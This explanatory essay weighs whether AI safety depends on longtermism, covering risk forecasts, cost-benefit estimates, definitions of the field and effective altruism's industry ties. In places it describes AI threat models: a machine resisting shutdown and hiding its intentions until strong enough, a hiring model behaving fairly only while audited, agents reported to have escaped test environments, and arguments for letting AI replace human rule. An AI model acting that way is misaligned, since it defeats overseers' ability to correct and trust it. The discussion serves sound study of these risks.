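Russell reaches his worry about AI through a coffee-fetching robot and Bengio reaches his through his grandchild, so perhaps nobody needs a theory about the far future, or about the best use of charity, to think that AI safety deserves public money. Several people within effective altruism have argued this. They point out that an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, and say this is reason enough to try to prevent one. Of the five premises behind work on AI risk, they keep the ones about AI itself. They count only present people when judging how bad the harm would be, and their argument doesn't depend on comparing AI safety with other causes.

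### "You and everyone you know"

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, made this case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022). Effective altruists were then putting the word "longtermism" on their funds and on a forthcoming book, and Alexander thought it a poor way to introduce the danger from AI. He relied on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For anyone under about 50, Alexander wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". People can consider whether that is true without first debating whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. That debate may take up the whole conversation, and they will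 still need convincing about AI.

Alexander also argued that a thoughtful person who ignores the far future will nearly always pick the same projects as a longtermist. He could think of a few exceptions, such as a tiny rise in economic growth that compounds over centuries. To get a sharp conflict, he had to invent a choice that nobody faces, between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people, while a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war. In a more realistic case, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which good global health charities could save for $30 million. Alexander thought that $30 million spent on existential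 risk could probably do much better than one in a million. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures it would achieve only about a third of that chance, so his claim that the two outlooks agree depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, reduced the argument further the same year, to two claims: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought both claims strange enough that a newcomer should doubt them, and saw this as a reason not to add disputed moral philosophy to the pitch. He himself worked full time on AI risk while doubting utilitarianism, leaning towards a person-affecting view and caring more about people alive today than about distant generations. He also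 did not think anyone had to accept the mathematics of expected value, since people who have never heard of it still insist that bridges and aeroplanes be very safe.

In July 2022 a 23-year-old man living in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, made the point about himself. He combined Cotra's dates with another researcher's estimate that AI, once it matched human abilities, would have a 7.9 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He calculated that he had a 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI within 30 years and, using British mortality tables, a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from anything else in that time. By his figures, if he died in those 30 years, there was a 41 per cent chance that AI would be the cause, making it more likely than any single disease or accident.

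A reader noticed that the author had not allowed for people who die of something else before the AI arrives, and corrected this small error without changing the result much. The reader also made a stronger objection, that dying young is unlikely in the first place and that the leading causes of early death are not necessarily the ones most worth fighting. The author agreed that self-interest gives nobody a good reason to work on AI safety, because one person changes the risk so little. He only wanted to show that the danger falls within ordinary lifetimes.

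MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was just coming out, replied to Alexander in the comments. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he was nervous about recruiting people to a means when the goal was something else. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined through what he called "holy shit x-risk" might drift away. Others might decide that the immensely long and happy life well-behaved AI could give them was worth the risk, and that it should be built quickly. (Bostrom takes up that trade-off in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.) And a person who worries only about being killed may not care whether a surviving civilisation gets locked into bad values. These concerns give longtermists a reason to keep promoting longtermism, but they don't show that anyone else needs to accept it before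 worrying about AI.

### What forecasters expect now

The forecasts in these posts date from 2022. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. These dates are surprisingly close to Cotra's. They may also be too late, because by early May 2026 the length of software task an Anthropic model could manage was already within about 20 minutes of what the panel's experts expected for the end of the year.

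The institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The young man's 3.7 per cent falls between the two figures for 2050. But a catastrophe on this definition could still leave most people alive, so his own chance of dying in one would be lower than the figures in the table. AI would probably not be his most likely cause of early death if progress is slow, but it might well be if progress is rapid.

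The timing of dangerous AI matters more to this argument than to the longtermist one. If dangerous AI were 200 years away, a longtermist would have almost as much reason to worry as if it were close, while a person who cares only about those now living would have none. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024) reports that people often begin by saying AI wouldn't kill anyone, then gradually reveal that they don't expect it to exist in their lifetimes. The post therefore advises settling when AI will arrive before discussing whether it would kill anyone.

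### What the American government would pay

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* quantifies the case for protecting people alive today from catastrophes. It uses the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies value lives by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

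Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is steady. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

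They propose a package of measures against all three. It includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network that watches waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that figure plausible, they ask the reader to picture a great many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The rest is arithmetic:

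1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that kills five billion gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
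4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the package passes, even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate in official use. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. This figure excludes foreigners and anyone who would be born after a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with that cut and the standard official values, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

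The total is a poor guide to AI spending, however, because nearly $300 billion of the itemised cost goes on biological threats and "up to $10 billion" on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI part separately, but their figures can be used to do so. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself with a cut of about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe this decade. Counting only Americans now alive raises the required cut to about 0.002 points. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1 per cent per decade, so the smaller cut would remove roughly one part in 700 of it. That is a very low bar, and the spending could meet it despite a great deal of waste and error.

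Jones (2025) asked the question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* and came to much larger sums. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk and how much spending could reduce it, and placed no value on future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

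His percentages look too high on his own figures. In the central case, the country spends 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years and cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth about $33,000 to each person, while the ten years of spending cost each person about $134,000 at today's GDP of $85,000 a head. He seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with a benefit that takes ten years of spending to achieve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that people would give up even more, 70 per cent of consumption or above, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. But in that calculation they gain an indefinitely long and prosperous life, so it is no guide to what mortal people would pay.

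Shulman and Thornley's calculation is the stronger of the two because it requires so little, but its result still depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones assumes in his central case that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. If the first $10 billion removed risk at no more than that average rate, the AI part of the package would fail Shulman and Thornley's test. It is reasonable to expect the first billions to remove far more risk per dollar than the average over many trillions, but nobody has measured this.

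### Guesses as a basis for policy

The risk figures are judgements, as Shulman and Thornley say. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should therefore not use them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have watched thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There is no past record or working theory for human extinction from AI, so estimates of its probability are opinion. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

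Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a number below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than one who always reported the true probability. Someone who forecasts elections very well could therefore overstate the risk from AI a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

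Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it often suffices that the risk exceeds some low value. This is a strong answer for the AI spending. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 0.05 points per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Ten billion dollars would have to remove about a thirtieth of that to be worth spending, which is harder than removing one part in 700 but not absurd. But if the true risk for the decade is one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only about $650 million, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts cannot rule out a risk that low. Spending on pandemics is easier to defend because, unlike AI, they have a historical record. The world has had about one as bad as Covid-19 per century, and Shulman and Thornley show that their biological measures are worth the money on that record alone.

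Still, a government that spends nothing is also acting on an estimate that the risk is too small or too hard to reduce to be worth $10 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about the policies they mainly have in mind, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. A ban puts heavy burdens on particular people and companies, who can fairly demand a better justification than a contested estimate of the risk. Paying for research spreads a small cost over every taxpayer, as governments do for many dangers they cannot measure well.

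### How much to ask of the living

Shulman and Thornley have a further reason for leaving future generations out. They think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, then almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky technologies and build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to fund these measures, and voters would vote it out.

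Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists would lose little by settling for the ordinary test, because most of the cheapest ways to reduce existential risk already pass it, and because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point, as would an early-warning network that halves the second. But once the country has one of them, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point. Refuges are the main measure the ordinary test would exclude, since they would save few people now alive, but they might let a handful of survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for refuges out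 of moral conviction. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, disagreed about the overshoot in a comment on the chapter. He argued that many moral views make it especially bad to be the generation that ends humanity. Conservatives in the tradition of Edmund Burke hold such a view without adding up future happiness, because they see society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. He also argued that caring equally about people in all periods does not entitle a state to demand unlimited sacrifices from the living. Most people think foreigners matter as much as compatriots but still accept limits on what anyone must give up for them. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted the world to raise its spending on existential risks about a hundredfold, to more than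 it spends on ice cream, and perhaps in the longer run to 1 per cent of its income.

The reply to Ord conceded that other longtermist arguments don't call for excessive spending, but said they don't show a finance ministry where to set the limit either. A Burkean can say that extinction would be a terrible betrayal, but not how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. Cost-benefit analysis can determine that amount, but only because it leaves the betrayal out of the calculation.

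Both sides seem right. Ord shows that one can give extinction special weight without becoming a fanatic, and Shulman and Thornley show that a government can act without giving it special weight. They disagree partly about what "longtermist" means, because Ord is inclined to call the Burkean one too. If the definition is that broad, many people who have never heard of longtermism already hold it, and the claim that AI safety doesn't need it becomes less interesting.

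### A government's test and a donor's

A project can be well worth a government's money without being the best use of a donor's, because a donor who wants to do the most good can save lives far more cheaply in poor countries. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calculated that removing one percentage point of existential risk would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation, so at $5 million a life the American government should be willing to pay up to $16.5 trillion for it. By his figures, a donor who counts everyone alive, and who could otherwise give to the best global health charities, should pay no more than $234 billion, about 70 times less.

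In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland compared AI safety with other causes a donor might fund, leaving out future people. His rough costs per life saved, or the equivalent for animals, were $375 for AI safety, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for biosecurity, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. Lifland didn't think AI safety's lead meant much, since several of the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. His AI figure assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Under Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, the cost is about $12,500 a life, more than 30 times as high. Lifland concluded that a donor who ignores future people has no clear reason to put AI safety ahead of the alternatives, and that a strong preference for it may depend on caring about future people.

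Two further points weaken the case for donating to reduce existential risk if only present people count. Many of those alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, so counting all eight billion overstates what present people stand to lose. Donors also take the cheapest opportunities first. Todd guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but that after tens of billions an extra dollar might do 10 to 100 times less good. At that point a donor who cared only about present people could easily do more good by funding bednets.

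Nanda had allowed for this, saying that a reasonable person could accept his two claims and still put global poverty, factory farming or climate change first. Alexander conceded less. He doubted that anyone really chooses causes by such sums, which leave out questions like whether human extinction would end the suffering of farm animals. But he also told Lifland that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone. A donor who shares that feeling even moderately has an additional reason to prefer AI safety, which the government in Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't need.

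## The view that AI safety is a wider field than either

The calculations of Shulman and Thornley, of Jones, and of Lifland all treat AI safety as the prevention of a catastrophe. Some researchers think that treating it this way causes most of the confusion with longtermism. They see AI safety as long-established safety engineering applied to AI, and the people who worry about extinction as only one part of the field. Accounts of the field's origins also differ. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) starts instead with the people who made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe.

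### What 383 papers were about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know what published research on AI safety deals with. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. That gave 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers, among them "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", gave another 117. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not present safe AI as a clear need, or that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

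1. Noise and outliers: the system makes mistakes when its data are corrupted, mislabelled or unusual.
2. Lack of monitoring: nobody can tell how it reaches its outputs.
3. Misspecification: its designers misunderstood what it had to do, or built it badly.
4. Lack of control: it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
5. Unsafe exploration: a machine that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous.
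6. Adversarial attacks: someone feeds it inputs or training data meant to make it fail.
7. Changing conditions: the world stops resembling the data it learned from.
8. Undesirable behaviour: it rewrites itself, tampers with its own reward or resists correction.

The papers that treat extinction as a basic problem of AI safety were in the last and smallest group. Most of the methods were practical too. The largest group of methods was algorithms tested on data, such as classifiers that tolerate errors or ways to make a network forget private information. Kasirzadeh (2025) estimated in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

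Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that equating AI safety with existential risk does harm in three ways. It puts off researchers who care about safety but do not share the fear of extinction, or the effective altruism and longtermism that often go with it. It leads the public to think that safety concerns only extreme scenarios. It may also lead people who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

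The way the review selected papers explains part of the result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it brought in many papers on noisy data by people who may never have called themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out most unreviewed papers and online forums such as LessWrong, where worry about extinction is most common. But it dropped papers about a single use too, which removed much ordinary engineering. The review is good evidence that much safety work makes sense without any view about extinction. It is weak evidence about why people do the work, because it counted explicit mentions, and a researcher who fears extinction can write a paper on teaching machines human preferences without mentioning that fear.

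*Whose Safety?* started from the opposite definition and found something similar. It used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and counted as safety only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Of the 2,182 papers that qualified, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The figure of 28 understates the concern with catastrophe, since some people study interpretability to catch a scheming model, though the same research is also useful to someone who only wants to stop a chatbot from leaking private data.

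### A definition by harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project ought to count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They suspect that many researchers would agree if asked, but act as if the field were smaller.

People who hold this view reject two narrower definitions of AI safety. One limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The other makes it a branch of safety engineering, so that work counts only if it uses engineers' methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. This second definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license the largest models.

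They argue that a good definition should explain why the research belongs together and help to reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, which someone who studies only the instructions will miss. On the second, they imagine two papers that report similar experiments on a present-day model. If AI safety covers only future catastrophe, then only the paper that links its results to superhuman AI counts as safety research, which favours people who already believe in such a catastrophe.

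*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a related problem about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One definition of the harm a safety case must rule out is "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Under that definition, a model with a badly specified goal might not count as a hazard until it had caused damage on that scale, even though the fault was present from the start.

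If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, work on bias, misinformation and privacy is AI safety in the full sense. They want it to appear at the same conferences as work on catastrophe, and they want governments to consult both kinds of expert. On their view, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should be open to projects that never mention existential risk. Their definition still leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people already harmed, and on using AI to make life better.

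One worry is that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority and would still come first if work on them reduced harm the most, but they suspect that other work would reduce it more.

Their case that the wide definition reduces harm is less convincing than their case that it explains the field. They compare a research community that always picks the most useful project with communities that may pick only from a restricted list, a setup that almost guarantees the first will do better. But a definition only settles who belongs to a field, and a broad field can still choose its projects badly. Nor does a narrow field have to cause harm. Cardiologists don't study cancer, and medicine is no worse for it as long as somebody else does. Ranking projects by the harm they prevent also brings back the question of whether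 extinction should come first, which the definition seemed to avoid. If the loss of all future generations counts as a harm, preventing extinction may rank first again.

### Long-term risk without longtermism

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It accepts that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. But it rejects longtermist arithmetic, because no wrong done to people today can outweigh the summed interests of endless future generations.

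They object to the calculation partly because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, they regard the probabilities as personal judgements. They add that dangers that are easy to model may get too much attention. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and that failure could leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They also hold that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh violations of basic rights.

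They also criticise the fatalism of people who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask how to align it. They argue that citizens should instead be asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. AlgorithmWatch assesses how AI systems affect fundamental rights, has studied chatbots and election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and reports on data centres and the workers who train AI.

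Much of this is a fair reply to strong longtermism, but it doesn't answer the argument based on the interests of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley put a finite price on American lives and left out later generations. A person killed by an AI system has also plainly had a right violated. The charge of fatalism doesn't fit MIRI either, since MIRI wants governments to stop AI development. The paper's best point is about institutions. A state that can't make a company obey the law on an ordinary screening tool is unlikely to manage a system that is trying to evade it.

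### Who is in control

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, defines AI safety more narrowly, as mainly about what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control of the world. He assigns present systems and problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use to AI ethics. He allows for grey areas, but he objects to calling the fields "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts expect the decisive breakthrough within years.

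He treats control as a separate problem because a machine much better than people at gaining power might have aims that differ from ours. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it would then have reason to resist being switched off, and also to gather resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Unlike a cracked aircraft wing, such a system would try to pass its inspection, so the first failure anyone noticed could be too severe to recover from.

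That is a serious difficulty for people who want to treat AI safety as part of older engineering. In response to doubts that today's remedies will scale to superintelligence, Kasirzadeh points out that aircraft inspection became strict through decades of learning from failures. But regulators could learn from every plane crash because they survived it, and they might not survive a failure involving superintelligence. The comparison is stronger if smaller failures come first, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environments without causing a global catastrophe.

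People on the narrow side also complain that the term has become so broad that it no longer identifies their concern. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* gives the example of Yarin Gal, a research director at the British government's institute, who used the label "AI safety" for his own work but not the newer "AI existential safety". As Tech Policy Press noted, President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" for everything from civil rights and job disruption to biosecurity. That breadth let opponents dismiss the whole subject, including fears of extinction, as "wokeness". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) records, refocused it on national security and crime.

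AI safety can be defined narrowly without relying on longtermism. Häggström still thinks the core longtermist argument is valid, but like Alexander he finds it a roundabout way to persuade the public. He also doubts that attention to the risk of extinction detracts from AI ethics. He cites two studies, though he considers neither conclusive. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after a surge of news about extinction. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

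### A hiring model that discriminates

Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model trained on its past hiring decisions, and the model rejects qualified Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call this a safety problem and Häggström would call it an ethics problem. So far the dispute is about words, because they would presumably agree that the company should fix it. Under either name, discrimination law applies, and engineers would compare rejection rates, look for the cause and retrain the model. But even the wide definition covers only part of the case, because giving a rejected applicant an explanation and a right of appeal is a matter of justice more than of preventing harm.

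The word "safety" starts to matter when rules depend on it. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which discoveries about a model require them to act. According to *Whose Safety?*, these typically cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception and sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. Most of the others would not require a company to act if it found that its model discriminated in hiring. A rule on discrimination would close that gap whether or not it was called a safety rule, but companies may be more likely to write one if they think of discrimination as a safety issue.

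Relabelling would not supply the skills, however. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. Bias in automated decisions was the most common specific risk in the ethics papers, while the safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias. If a company gave the hiring model to its safety team, the people best able to fix it might never see it.

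No definition settles how much effort each problem deserves. Suppose the hiring model wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year. Someone who puts the yearly chance that AI kills everyone at one in 100,000 expects an average of 80,000 deaths a year, while someone who puts it at one in a billion expects eight. The first will probably work on controlling AI and the second on hiring, and neither has to count future generations to make that choice. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace the quarrel partly to disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. They also find a difference in values. Many AI ethics researchers give special weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens, and might put the 20,000 rejected applicants first even if they accepted the higher estimate of the risk.

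The two problems can also occur in the same system. If the hiring model could detect an audit and treated applicants fairly only during it, an auditor who compared rejection rates would find nothing wrong. A lawyer who cared only about discrimination would then need the methods researchers are developing to catch AI systems that deceive their operators.

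## The view that AI safety should break with effective altruism

Dan Hendrycks shares Häggström's fear that machines could take control of the world. He runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction signed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he thinks an international AI arms race would have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. In September 2026 he warned that the utilitarians who work at AI companies, many of whom have roots in effective altruism, are a further danger. Two months later Connor Williams argued that effective altruists are the wrong people to lead the effort to stop AI.

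Both essays appeared in AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary. The Center for AI Safety announced the site's launch in its *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, and AI Frontiers lists the centre as its supporter and Hendrycks as its editor-in-chief. This call for a break therefore comes from inside AI safety, and largely from one institution. Open Philanthropy has funded that institution too, so a critic who classified people by their donors would probably count Hendrycks as part of effective altruism, the movement he attacks.

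### Shares in the companies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have come to depend too much on the AI industry and are too willing to let AI run the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. The essay came out on 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market launch. Zvi (2026) also noted the launch in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*.

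Someone who owns a lot of Anthropic stock and helps decide whether its next model is safe has a conflict of interest, however honest they are, because they stand to lose money by saying no. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been unusually open about this. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was moving to the company to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it could be. He accepted Anthropic shares and planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see the shares lose value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader replied that a person in that job should make sure they wouldn't lose "huge sums of money" by finding that further training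 was unsafe.

The reader's standard seems right, and it already applies to auditors, who may not own shares in the companies they audit. But it isn't specific to effective altruism. An engineer who owns the same shares has the same conflict, even if they have never heard of the movement. When Hendrycks worked with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, he dealt with his own conflict by taking no equity and a salary of $1 a year, as TIME reported.

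Effective altruism is distinctive in how closely its members are tied to one company, Anthropic. Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. If a company's employees, its critics and the people who pay the critics are old friends, one person giving up their shares won't solve much. This is the best argument for Williams's first charge, and its strength depends on how much of the field's money comes from Anthropic's staff.

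Some activists also think the movement was too timid with the public. Evan Gaensbauer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruists "direly underestimated the public", while groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, did not. Close ties to the industry could explain such timidity, but so could an honest belief that quiet persuasion works better.

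Williams's complaint applies even if the people who issue these warnings are sincere, because a frightened person with a fortune in AI shares still has a reason to prefer the remedies that keep the company in business. A popular defence of these people, Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), addresses a different charge, that AI companies talk about extinction to boost their stock. Alexander replies that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't answer the complaint about financial interests.

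### From utilitarianism to replacement

Hendrycks makes a more serious charge, that utilitarians might let AI systems replace humanity. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. On this view, if AI systems can feel, their pleasure and pain count as much as ours, and they might be capable of far more pleasure than we are, while using less energy and existing in much greater numbers. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could become real versions of the utility monster, an imaginary creature philosophers have long used to object to utilitarianism. The monster benefits so much more from every resource than anyone else does that a utilitarian ought to give it everything.

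His argument applies even to people who don't want human extinction. Suppose the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge of every part of society. A utilitarian at an AI company might believe that AI would govern better, and that human rule would prevent an enormous number of happy digital lives from existing. That person might be tempted to release systems able to take control, even at some risk of human extinction.

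Greaves and MacAskill's population figures show how strong the temptation could be. Suppose human rule guarantees 10^14 future lives on Earth, while a handover has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of leading to 10^24 happy lives, most of them digital. The handover is then worth 5 × 10^23 lives in expectation, five billion times as much as human rule. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance of going well, a handover would be worth ten times as much as human rule.

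But this calculation holds only if human rule lasts for ever. If a later generation can still choose to share power with AI, then waiting only causes a delay, which matters little to a total utilitarian, as Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste showed. So a total utilitarian should take the gamble only if the chance won't come again. Hendrycks says that utilitarians call a decision to keep humans in charge "lock-in", and anyone who thinks such a decision is permanent does have the motive he describes.

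### What the named people said

Does anyone hold the view that Hendrycks fears? He cites several people, and what they said varies a good deal.

| Who | What they said | Did they welcome replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, philosophers | In the long run total wellbeing "would be much greater" in a world of digital minds than in one of "life as we know it" | No; they describe a compromise that leaves humans a share |
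| Matthew Adelstein, utilitarian writer | Society should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" | No, but humans would give up power |
| Tom Davidson, researcher at the think tank Forethought | "Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover" | No; he was comparing AI with a single human ruler |
| Richard Sutton, AI pioneer | "We should not resist succession" | Yes; he said extinction "would be OK" if humans were holding the universe back |
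| Larry Page, co-founder of Google | Digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" | Yes, by report |
| Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist | Staying "anchored to the human form" is counter-productive if the aim is more intelligence | Very nearly |

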